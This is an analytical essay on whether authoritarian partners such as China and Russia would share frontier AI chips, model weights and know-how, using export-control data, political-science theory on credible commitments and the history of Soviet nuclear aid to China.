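# Would authoritarian partners share frontier AI chips, models and know-how with each other?

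## What could be shared, and between whom

In May 2026 German Gref, who runs Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, told state television that he hoped to use Chinese chips for the bank's GigaChat language model, Reuters reported. Reuters also cited a person with knowledge of his talks in China about access to the chips, who said they were inconclusive (AsiaOne, *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia*, 2026).

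China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are all autocracies, meaning that no free election can remove their rulers. They cooperate in trade, arms and diplomacy and oppose American influence, but they have no common alliance. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the means to build them, and only China among the four is close to the frontier. Whether China and its partners would share those means with each other matters a good deal for American policy, because a ban on selling AI chips to Russia, for example, achieves little if Russia can get comparable chips from China.

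### What there is to share

"Sharing AI" can mean sharing at least six things: chips, chipmaking equipment, remote access to chips, published model weights, private model weights, and know-how. These differ in what the giver loses and whether it can later undo the sharing.

| Asset | What the giver loses | Can the giver take it back? | What the receiver still needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | The chips | No, but it can refuse replacements | Power, networking, software, a model |
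| Chipmaking tools | The machines, and perhaps a future customer | No, but it can withhold parts and service | The rest of a factory, skilled staff |
| Remote computing | Use of the chips while the rental lasts | Yes, at once | A model, and trust in the host |
| Published weights | Nothing further | No | Chips to run them |
| Unpublished weights | Its lead over the receiver | No | Chips to run them |
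| Know-how | Its experts' time, and some of its lead | No | People who can absorb it, and equipment |

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. The most advanced Chinese one is Huawei's Ascend 950, and every unit that goes to Russia is one a Chinese company does not get. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were all rushing to order it when Gref made his remark, according to Reuters. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from the American market leader, Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output will provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Since training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, a token shipment would not help Russia much.

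A lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light, could be worth more than a crate of chips, because its owner can make new chips for years. But it is only one of many machines a chip factory needs, and China has little lithography equipment to spare. American controls keep the most advanced machines out of the country, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese substitutes are unlikely before 2030. Leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and Epoch AI finds that a shortage of this memory is the current bottleneck in Huawei's production.

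With remote computing, a customer sends data and code to a data centre abroad and gets the results back, so no hardware crosses a border. The owner can end the arrangement by closing the customer's account. Frontier training in China still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, which Chinese labs reach through offshore partners, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of China's main AI conference. A new decree also lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Putin signed it after Ukrainian drones targeted data centres and supercomputers in Russia, according to AsiaOne.

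Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. The original owner keeps the weights after sharing them, and nobody can recall the copies. Several Chinese labs publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and their motive seems mostly commercial. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that free weights could spread Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, far beyond the company's own computers.

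A Russian developer can download such a model without anyone's help, but needs chips to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at a compact four bits each. The Ascend 950 version with the most memory holds 144 gigabytes, so just holding one copy of the model takes ten of Huawei's best chips.

Unpublished weights are the same kind of file as published ones, but if China gave them to Russia privately, that would be evidence that it wants to help Russia. A Russian download of a published model is no such evidence, because Brazil and the United States can download it too. The giver of unpublished weights would keep its own copy but lose its lead and any control over where the file went next. Beijing may be reluctant to give even paying foreigners access to its best models. Graylin and colleagues note that by July 2026 the press had reported that Beijing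 was considering export limits on them.

Know-how is the skill and unpublished detail behind a technology, and much of it is in people's heads. It moves when engineers change jobs or spend months beside the people they are teaching. Every chip manufacturer has its own design rules, so switching a chip from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to another plant is only slightly easier than developing it from scratch, according to the Carnegie Endowment in 2023. AI software has a milder version of the same problem. Chinese labs that use domestic chips have to spend engineers' time adapting models to the hardware. A Russian team that received Ascend chips would have to do that work too, and would do it slowly unless some Chinese engineers came with them.

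### How deep a transfer goes

The important difference between one "technology transfer" and another is how much the receiver can do alone afterwards. Transfers can be sorted into four depths, by whether the receiver can use the technology, maintain it, make it, or design it.

Using means operating a finished product. For example, Russia has reportedly deployed a Chinese-made laser, the Silent Hunter, against drones, according to the *China-Russia Fact Sheet* (2026) by the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Maintaining means keeping the product running without the maker's help. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030* mentions reports that Russia smuggles in old lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML for its chip industry, along with spare parts for them.

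Whether a country can make a system itself is harder to determine, because the answer can differ for each part. Russia builds its own Garpiya-A1 attack drones but depends on China for their engines. It has raised production with Chinese engines, and Chinese companies have shipped engines labelled "industrial refrigeration units" to a sanctioned Russian arms maker.

Designing means being able to create the next version. Huawei designs its own AI chips, but a teardown described by Epoch AI found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix inside its leading chip of 2025. In most industries a country learns to make a product before it learns to design one, but a chip company can evidently be good at design and still lack the factories.

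The same depths apply to AI models. A bank that runs a downloaded model is using it. If its engineers can retrain the model on Russian text and fix it when it fails, they can maintain it. Making means training a comparable model from scratch, and designing means finding the improvements that lead to the next generation. Published weights let a competent team use and maintain a model fairly cheaply. They help much less with making or designing one, because the file does not include the training data, the training code or the record of what the developers tried and dropped.

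### Who holds what in late 2026

China has very good models. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of the other leading American models in the comparison. The software developer Simon Willison observed that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before.

China's supply of AI chips, however, is limited. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, while Google alone had about a quarter. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, so China has access to somewhat more, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could come close to closing the gap. China is the only member of the group with AI chips to give,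 but its own firms are renting them overseas, which weakens the case for expecting it to equip its partners.

Russia makes no advanced chips. Its supercomputers for AI training date from before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and run on older Nvidia chips. Its imports of the relevant chips have fallen 84% from before the war, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of UN trade data in To Vima's *Putin wanted AI supremacy*. Trade data will miss some chips that arrive through intermediaries. Russia's own lithography tool works at the 350-nanometre level, and mass production had not begun when Tom's Hardware described it. China's best plants work at about 7 nanometres, which means denser circuits.

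Russian models are better than that would suggest, at least by Russian accounts. Putin has said that Russia is one of only three countries that can develop their own AI models, according to Euronext's *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model*, a count that leaves out France and South Korea. Anton Frolov, who heads generative AI at Sberbank, was more modest in an interview with the Russian news service Vesti. He said Russian models were about six months behind China's and twelve behind the best American ones, and blamed mainly access to chips, as Feshchuk (2026) reported in *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*. Frolov is hardly a neutral judge, but a short lag is roughly what one would expect if Russian developers build on Chinese releases, and The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* finds that they increasingly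 do. In that case, one could infer little from the lag about what Russia could train from scratch.

Public evidence on Iran and North Korea is thin. Neither country makes advanced chips or has released a model near the frontier. Almost anything worth having in frontier AI would therefore have to come from China, and its partners would have to offer something else in return, such as oil, weapons technology or wartime experience.

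### Partnerships of differing strength

China and Russia declared a "no limits" partnership weeks before the 2022 invasion, and Xi Jinping and Putin have met more than 40 times since 2013, but the two countries have no formal alliance. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission believes Beijing is deliberately avoiding one because binding commitments could oblige it to take the same risks as Russia or share the consequences.

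The firmest written commitments involve North Korea. China has had a mutual-defence treaty with it since 1961. Russia signed one in June 2024, and North Korea soon sent thousands of troops to support Russian operations against Ukraine. China responded coolly to the Russian treaty, calling it a matter for the two countries. Iran has less to rely on. It signed a 25-year cooperation agreement with China in 2021 and a strategic partnership treaty with Russia in January 2025, but the Russian treaty does not oblige either side to defend the other.

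No single treaty binds China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The first three belong to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, two loose groupings of mostly non-Western states, but North Korea belongs to neither. In July 2026 China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding signatories. These reportedly include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil and Indonesia, so the organization is poorly suited to be a bloc of authoritarian states. At the launch, Xi mostly offered training, with 5,000 places over five years for people from developing countries.

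### Export controls and secondary sanctions

An export control bans sending a good or technology abroad or requires a licence for it. The United States has cut Russia off from advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine, and has restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. It can enforce these rules well beyond its borders because foreign factories rely on American equipment and software. It also revises these rules. McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that in December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than any it had allowed before.

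Secondary sanctions are penalties on firms in third countries that deal with a sanctioned party. A Chinese bank or chipmaker that supplies Russia breaks no Chinese law, but it may lose access to dollars or to American technology. The threat works up to a point. In October 2025 Chinese state-owned companies suspended purchases of Russian seaborne oil for fear of such penalties, but buyers then found ways around the sanctions, and China's imports of Russian crude ended the year only about 8% lower.

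The Carnegie Endowment thought in 2023 that Chinese firms would probably observe the sanctions on Russia, because they had seen what American measures did to Huawei. That was wrong for ordinary chips. China accounted for 90% of all sanctioned technology entering Russia in 2026, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The prediction has held so far for better chips. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *In Russia, the Chips are Down* attributes the lower quality of Chinese replacement parts to fear of secondary sanctions and to national security concerns. China is also short of AI chips itself, so if none reach Sberbank, scarcity may be as good an explanation as sanctions.

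### Trade, transfer and joint development

Evidence of "cooperation" between these states is often too narrow for the claims people use it to support. It may show only that they trade, as China and Russia did in 2024, when their trade reached a record $244.8 billion. A sale of Ascend chips to Sberbank would also be trade, giving Russia computing power without bringing it any closer to making a chip.

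To judge whether authoritarian partners transfer the ability to make things, one would look for drawings, production equipment and instructors, and then for what the receiver can do after the instructors leave. The volume of trade does not show this. Russia began supplying China with designs and equipment for nuclear power plants in the 1990s, and later with fuel. China is now self-sufficient in significant aspects of the fuel cycle, but that alone does not establish how much of the skill came from Russia.

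Leaked documents describe a Chinese proposal to work with Russia on swarms of attack drones. Russia would contribute its knowledge of the front line, and China its AI systems and factories. The proposal has not yet become a programme. Joint development would require more trust than a sale, because each side's engineers would see up close how the other side works.

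## Why an autocracy would share or withhold technology: theory

The simplest reason for China to supply Russia with AI chips or models is money, which is reason enough if China has plenty to sell. There are also political reasons. If two states have a common enemy, strengthening one also hurts the enemy, so the giver benefits even if the receiver pays little. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that a common enemy made states more likely to help others towards nuclear weapons.

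A giver may also want the receiver to depend on it. If Sberbank built its systems on Huawei chips, it would need Huawei's replacements, repairs and software updates, and Beijing could delay these in a dispute. Setting standards has a similar effect on a larger scale, because engineers who have learned to program one company's chips tend to keep buying them. A giver may also share in return for something that is hard to buy elsewhere. China, which has not fought a major war since 1979, might want Russia's data from several years of drone warfare.

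But the receiver may become a rival. China and the Soviet Union signed an alliance in 1950 and fought on their border in 1969. The receiver may also copy the technology and sell it in competition with the giver. Russia has reason to expect this from China, which copied its fighter aircraft. Secrets can leak to an enemy through spies, defectors or equipment captured in battle, and the transfer may bring sanctions on the giver. Most of these harms would come later, if at all, while the giver is usually paid soon.

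### The commitment problem

Suppose Russia asks China for the complete design of an AI chip and for engineers to teach Russians how to make it. In return, Russia offers cheap oil for ten years and promises never to pass the design on. Both governments would gain if Russia kept its word.

Suppose China offers Russia technical knowledge in return for years of cheap oil. Russia has every reason to promise whatever China asks until it receives the knowledge. After that, each further year of cheap oil costs Russia money and brings it nothing new. China cannot take the knowledge back, and no court can make Russia keep its side of the deal. Chinese officials can foresee this, so they will doubt the promise even if the Russians mean it. Because of this commitment problem, as political scientists call it, the deal may fail even though both sides would have been better off with it.

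China can partly solve this problem in three ways. It can ask for payment up front, although Russia may then doubt that China will deliver. It can hand over the technology in stages and stop if Russia stops paying. Or it can rely on the threat of retaliation elsewhere in the relationship, since Russia will keep its word as long as it would lose more from retaliation than it would save by cheating. That threat is substantial because China supplies most of the sanctioned technology that Russia imports.

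These solutions work better for shallow transfers than for deep ones. A receiver that can only use chips has to come back for more, but once it can design its own, it no longer needs the giver. A deep transfer therefore removes the leverage that was supposed to make the receiver keep its side of the deal. Model weights can't be recalled once shared, but models become outdated quickly, so a receiver that wants next year's version has a reason to cooperate this year, as long as the giver stays ahead.

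The receiver also has to trust the giver. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, discusses Libya's attempt to buy a complete system for making nuclear weapons from the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. If the system had arrived, Libya would have depended on its supplier for the skills to assemble a weapon, and Khan could have sold it slightly defective equipment. A Russian bank running its models on rented Chinese servers would have a similar worry. Because the receiver dislikes the dependence that attracts the giver, the receiver may insist on more of the technology and know-how than the giver wants to share.

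### Do autocracies keep their promises to each other?

Political scientists have argued for thirty years over whether autocracies are worse than democracies at making believable promises. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, found that military alliances between democracies lasted longer than mixed alliances or those between non-democracies. This was somewhat surprising, because elections keep replacing the leaders who made the promises. Gaubatz thought that the values and institutions of liberal democracies made up for this turnover. Duration is a rough measure of reliability, though, since an alliance can also end because it has done its job.

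*Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (Leeds, 1999) gives more reason to expect autocracies to cooperate with each other. In its game-theoretic model, leaders differ in how credibly they can commit, how well they can withstand the consequences of a failed policy and how easily they can adjust to changes abroad. The model implies that two autocracies, like two democracies, will cooperate more readily than a mixed pair. Leeds tested this prediction on COPDAB, a database of friendly and hostile events between states during the Cold War, and the data fitted it.

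The two results are compatible, because Gaubatz measured how long formal promises last and Leeds measured how readily states cooperate. Autocracies may be quick to make deals and quick to drop them, which would suit a single sale of chips better than a ten-year programme to build a factory. The Cold War data may also overstate autocracies' willingness to cooperate, since many autocratic pairs belonged to the Soviet bloc and had limited choice.

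The type of autocracy also seems to matter. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez argued in 2014 that single-party regimes cooperate more than military or personalist ones, partly because their leaders have to answer to others. *Credible Autocracies*, a UCLA dissertation, finds that party-dominant regimes get into conflict with each other about as rarely as democracies do, although avoiding armed disputes is easier than honouring a bargain. These most encouraging findings are about pairs of party-run regimes, which hardly exist in this group. China is a single-party state, but Russia is much closer to personal rule, Iran is a theocracy, and North Korea is nominally run by a party but actually run by a family.

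A change of leader threatens autocracies' alliances more than democracies' when the new leader has a different base of domestic support, according to *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009). Leeds and Mattes later examined leadership transitions from 1918 to 2018 and again found democracies more consistent in foreign policy, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. The partnership between Xi and Putin has not yet been through a transition in either country. Putin turned 74 in October 2026, so a Chinese official weighing an irreversible transfer has to think about Putin's successor.

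In *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, Nieman and Gibler (2023) attribute the reliability of alliances to the geopolitical situation and the opportunities to break promises, rather than to regime type. If they are right, China and Russia will be fairly reliable partners for as long as both feel threatened by the United States, and it matters little that both are autocracies. This is probably the better guide for AI, because the older findings are about alliances and general diplomacy, where a partner cannot simply take the goods and leave.

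### Why know-how is hard to steal and hard to give

Even a state that trusted its partner completely would find some knowledge difficult to hand over. Sociologists distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and send, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire by doing. Dennis quotes the chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of tacit knowledge: "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but few could explain how.

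*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's 1995 summary of their research on weapons design, applies this to nuclear weapons. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb the Americans were about to test. Soviet designers set out to copy it. They included some of the best physicists in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Missing skills did not cause all of the delay, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. But Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

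An American case removes some of these complications. In 1952 the United States founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, whose designers had access to all the explicit knowledge of the first, Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed, one of them producing an explosion too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. Dennis notes that the designers were also trying new materials and techniques, so inexperience was not the only cause.

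Gifts have the same problem. In 1982, China reportedly gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons, but Dennis judges that this had little effect on how fast Pakistan got its own bomb. Sending people seems to work better. Physicists in the 1930s who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often needed someone trained at Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence had invented it. Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about fast-acting detonators. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a determined state but does not stop it.

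Copying has also become harder as weapons have grown more complex, according to Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018). They compared Germany's attempt to catch up with the British navy between 1890 and 1915 with China's attempt to imitate American stealth fighters. They concluded that the added complexity hinders imitators more than globalisation and better communications help them. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, they said that stolen designs may be out of date or omit how to combine the parts. A small variation in a jet engine's cooling holes can ruin it. China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet in 2019 its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

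Chip manufacturing leaves at least as little room for error, so the argument that complexity protects a technology probably applies to AI hardware too. It held up less well for drones. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded and that reliable drones were harder to develop than most people admitted, but Russia now mass-produces attack drones with Chinese engines. Complexity protects a technology only if the recipient needs the best version, and a cheap, mediocre one is good enough for many purposes.

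The obvious objection is that AI models are much easier to copy than jet engines. A file of model weights, unlike a bomb blueprint, is the finished product, and every copy is perfect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who steals the weights gets the model's capabilities without doing the research (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026). One leak can also supply many people. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, developers soon built a family of models on it (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Getting the file is harder than copying it, and as of December 2025 no theft of a closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed.

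Michael Horowitz considered a broader version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argued that because private companies lead AI research, AI should reach the world's armies faster than a purely military technology such as stealth, if military algorithms turn out to resemble civilian ones. But he also noted that the cost of computing might price out all but the wealthiest countries and companies. Russia's situation in 2026 partly fits both possibilities, since it can download strong Chinese models but has few chips for training.

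So the objection holds for using a model, but making the next one still takes experienced people. AI researchers move around, and trade-secret law generally lets them take their skills to a new employer. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China, so this movement probably helps China far more than Russia.

Tacit knowledge can also be built into a machine. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. It once required a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine for it. AI models that write code and run experiments may be automating AI engineering in the same way. If so, a gift of model weights would include some of the know-how.

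### An illustrative calculation

A simple sum shows how these considerations work together. The figures are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

Net value to the giver = B − S − (p × H) − (q × K)

B is what the giver gets from the deal after production costs, and S is what its own firms lose by going without the asset. The probability that the receiver will resell, copy or leak the technology, or break its promises, is p, and H is the harm this would do to the giver. The probability of sanctions is q, and K is the harm they would do.

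Suppose a shipment of AI chips brings the giver $100 million, but misuse by the receiver would cost the giver $200 million. The giver also faces a 5% chance of sanctions costing $1 billion, an expected cost of $50 million. A dependent receiver fears losing its supplies, so it has only a 10% chance of misusing the chips, compared with 40% for an independent one. If chips are scarce, the giver's own firms lose $50 million by going without them.

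S is zero for unpublished weights, because the giver keeps its own copy. But the giver cannot cut off a receiver that already has the file, so the probability of misuse is 40% even if the receiver is dependent. Misuse also costs more, say $500 million, because a leak could wipe out the giver's lead over everyone.

| Deal ($ million) | B | S | p × H | q × K | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
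| Plentiful chips, dependent receiver | 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Plentiful chips, independent receiver | 100 | 0 | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Scarce chips, dependent receiver | 100 | 50 | 20 | 50 | −20 |
| Scarce chips, independent receiver | 100 | 50 | 80 | 50 | −80 |
| Unpublished weights | 100 | 0 | 200 | 50 | −150 |
| Published weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the giver sells chips only to a dependent receiver, and only when it has chips to spare. It won't make even that sale if the probability of sanctions rises above 8%. But a dependent receiver desperate enough to pay $130 million could get scarce chips, because the net value would then be +10.

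The giver would have to gain more than $250 million from sharing unpublished weights to come out ahead. If the promise of next year's model kept the probability of misuse down to 10%, the giver would break even at $100 million, so the break-even point depends heavily on how much the receiver wants that model.

The row for published weights is all zeros because Russia pays nothing to download them, and anything it might do with the model became possible on the day of release. Publishing has costs and benefits, but they depend mostly on customers and competitors in the rest of the world.

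The calculation also treats the giver as one actor, but in practice companies do the selling. A company weighs its own revenue and exposure to sanctions, but gives little weight to the harm a leak would do to the Chinese state. A small trading firm with no American business has almost nothing to fear from sanctions, so it may sell technology that Beijing would rather keep at home. Large firms are more exposed and may refuse sales that Beijing would not mind.

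### Five predictions

If this reasoning is correct, dealings between authoritarian states should follow five patterns.

1. Finished goods move before designs, and designs move before the machines and instructors needed for production. When a giver does license production, it keeps control of some part that the receiver cannot make, such as an engine. A partner that handed over a complete production line early on, without being under any pressure, would be strong evidence against the theory.

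2. War deepens transfers, because a state at war will pay more and worry less about becoming dependent. Timing is the way to check this. The same partners should have refused similar requests in peacetime, or asked for much more in return.

3. Givers keep scarce goods at home. China should sell Russia plenty of ordinary chips and very few AI chips. Fear of sanctions predicts the same thing for now, but the two explanations will come apart if Huawei ever makes more AI chips than Chinese firms want. If Russia still cannot buy them then, scarcity was not the main obstacle.

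4. China's partners get its published models on the same terms as everyone else and do not get private copies of its unpublished ones. Remote access to an unpublished model would be consistent with the theory, since China could end it at any time.

5. Companies with a lot to lose from American sanctions stay away from Russia, and small or already sanctioned companies do the trading. Huawei is hard to place here. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2019, so it has less left to lose than most large Chinese companies, but its best chips have still relied on foreign memory.

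## The nuclear precedent: Soviet aid to China and later cases

In the 1950s the Soviet Union gave China much of what it needed to build an atomic bomb, but stopped before handing over a bomb. This is probably the best-documented case of one autocracy helping another develop a strategic technology, because historians can now read many of the letters and agreements. China and the Soviet Union were formal allies, so they started out closer than China and Russia are today.

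### From a research reactor to a promised bomb

Stalin offered China the protection of Soviet nuclear weapons but no help in making its own. In October 1954, Mao asked Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, for that help. The request took Khrushchev by surprise, according to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012). He advised Mao to spend China's money on its economy instead. But Khrushchev was competing with rivals for the Soviet leadership and wanted Mao on his side, so he offered him a small research reactor.

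Soviet scientists were keener to share nuclear technology. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*, examines two letters in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and senior officials urged Moscow to send nuclear equipment to its allies. The first dates from April 1954, six months before Mao's request. Its signatories wanted to counter American nuclear cooperation with Western Europe, and they hoped for exchanges with China's best physicists. They also noted that the equipment would yield at most five grams of plutonium a day. At that rate, producing the six kilograms or so needed for an early bomb would have taken more than three years.

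In April 1955 the Soviet Union and China signed an agreement on a reactor and a cyclotron for peaceful research. China's leaders had secretly approved a nuclear weapons programme that January.

The bigger change came in 1957, after Khrushchev's rivals tried to remove him in June. He won, but immediately sent a senior colleague to Beijing to ask for Mao's views, and Mao backed him. Within weeks the Soviet Union agreed to discuss weapons, and on 15 October the two countries signed an accord that met nearly all of China's requests. The Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and missiles.

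Shen and Xia see the accord as Khrushchev's repayment for Mao's support. Cui and Wang (2025), in *The Soviet Union's understanding and reaction to China's development of atomic bombs*, agree but think Moscow also expected the aid to make China more dependent and to give the Soviets some control over the pace of the Chinese programme. They concede that the relevant archives are still closed, so this is an inference. John Lewis and Xue Litai had earlier argued in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) that Moscow needed Chinese uranium. Shen and Xia object that a revised agreement in 1956 had already let China run its own uranium mines. Kurchatov's second letter mentions the allies' uranium, so it was a consideration, but the need for uranium doesn't explain why the Soviet answer changed in the summer of 1957.

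### What Moscow sent and what it kept back

Much of the promised help arrived. The research reactor started up in June 1958. The Soviet Union also sent machines for gas diffusion, which enriches uranium by pushing a uranium gas through porous barriers. It dismantled a separator that had 250 tons of electromagnets at a Moscow institute and shipped it to China. In 1958 alone it sent 111 nuclear experts and 43 geologists. Sixty railway cars brought R-2 missiles and related equipment, and by July 1958 more than 1,300 Chinese soldiers had learned to use such missiles.

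The R-2 had already left Soviet service, and the nuclear help had similar limits. According to Shen and Xia, each Soviet weapons specialist could lecture only on his own part of a bomb designed in 1951. Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a newer design. Some of the other advisers had not been told what they could disclose, so for fear of punishment they said little or repeated what was already in the newspapers. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the Chinese weapons programme, concluded that Moscow wanted China to copy outdated equipment and stay well behind.

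Soviet aid only partly fits the prediction that finished goods move before the machines and instructors needed to make them. Moscow sent missiles in that order, but for the bomb it sent machines and instructors first and withheld a finished sample, presumably because the sample was the most dangerous item and Chinese factories were years away from producing one. Khrushchev was also under political pressure when he signed, so the case doesn't refute the theory, but it suggests that suppliers hold back whatever they consider most dangerous, even if that is a finished product.

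### Why Moscow stopped

Historians disagree about when Khrushchev changed his mind about giving China the model bomb. Cui and Wang date the change to early 1958, when he pushed out a colleague who favoured the transfer and moved closer to one who opposed it. Shen and Xia cite a letter from April 1958 in which Khrushchev assured Beijing that the model would come quickly, so he was either bluffing or still meant to send it.

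By the end of that summer he had better reasons for doubt. China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting its ally, and Moscow feared that Mao would drag it into a war with the United States. Then an American Sidewinder missile, fired by a Taiwanese aircraft, landed in China without exploding. Moscow asked for the missile, but the Chinese at first refused because they were studying it. When they handed it over months later, the heat-seeking sensor was missing.

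The Soviet side began to stall. It asked China to build a special storeroom for the model bomb, then complained that the storeroom wasn't secure enough. By one Russian account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while officials waited for an order.

Moscow refused in June 1959 and gave its reasons in the *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The Soviet Union was negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain, and Moscow said the talks might fail if those countries learned that it was giving China a sample weapon. It also said that China would not have enough bomb material for at least two years, so it didn't need the design yet.

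Khrushchev probably did care about the talks, but Shen and Xia think he mainly wanted to warn China. Other military aid continued for a while, but relations got worse, and by late August 1960 every Soviet nuclear specialist had gone home, most taking their important documents with them.

The commitment problem was reversed here, because the giver, the Soviet Union, broke the deal. Mao had in effect kept his side in advance by supporting Khrushchev politically, and by 1959 Khrushchev was secure enough to do without that support. A Soviet diplomat in Beijing later called the refusal to honour the deal a "blunder", because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow without leverage.

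### What China kept, and how much time it saved

| Part of the programme | State when Soviet aid ended |
| --- | --- |
| Research reactor and cyclotron | Running |
| Uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou | Essentially complete |
| Reactor for producing plutonium | Foundations only |
| Plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel | Awaiting a decision |
| Training in nuclear engineering and design | About 260 Chinese trained |
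| Model bomb and blueprints | Never delivered |

Only nine of the 30 nuclear projects Moscow had promised were complete by September 1960. But the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was much further along than the plutonium reactor, and Ichikawa thinks this helps explain why China prioritized a uranium bomb. Even at Lanzhou, Moscow had not shared its advanced diffusion-barrier technology. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

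Estimates of how much time the aid saved vary widely. Cui and Wang report that some scholars, especially Soviet ones, put it at 10 to 15 years or more, while others think China could have built a bomb on its own by 1964 or 1965, which would mean the aid saved almost no time. Shen and Xia believe China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, but they don't say how long it would have taken.

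Soviet aid seems most likely to have saved China several years in building a bomb. Without it, China would have had to design and equip an enrichment plant from scratch, so the aid almost certainly saved some time. The highest estimates come mainly from the Soviet side, which wanted the credit, and some departing Soviet experts had badly underrated China, predicting that it would not have a bomb even in 20 years.

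China's later progress also suggests that it had gained more than machines. It exploded its first hydrogen device in December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic bomb, a shorter gap than for any of the other four early nuclear powers. The designers had little foreign help, according to Zhang (2024) in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*. The head of the Soviet experts had given a Chinese minister no useful answers about hydrogen bombs. Researchers borrowed every issue of the New York Times and Pravda since 1945 and found only one relevant sentence, which credited the American physicist Edward Teller with a "brilliant idea" without describing it.

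One Soviet design may even have delayed Chinese physicists. They had somehow obtained the "layer-cake", an atomic bomb boosted with hydrogen fuel, and studied it for about a year before concluding that it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* goes further and argues that foreign aid hindered China in the longer term, which is hard to accept given how much depended on Lanzhou.

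China could use partial Soviet help, in equipment and training, so well because it already had good physicists who could soon work without their Soviet teachers. Qian Sanqiang, who helped launch the hydrogen bomb research, had spent more than a decade in Paris with the Joliot-Curies, two of Europe's leading nuclear scientists, according to the Nuclear Museum. Peng Huanwu, who led that research from 1963, had studied under Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, and was probably the "Peng" whom Kurchatov praised in his first letter in 1954.

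### Kroenig's three conditions

A single case can't show when states usually share such technology, so Kroenig collected the known cases of "sensitive nuclear assistance". The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* defines this as state-sponsored transfers of bomb designs, weapons-grade material or the facilities for making it. His 2009 statistical study paired possible suppliers with possible recipients for each year and looked for what distinguished the few pairs in which a transfer took place.

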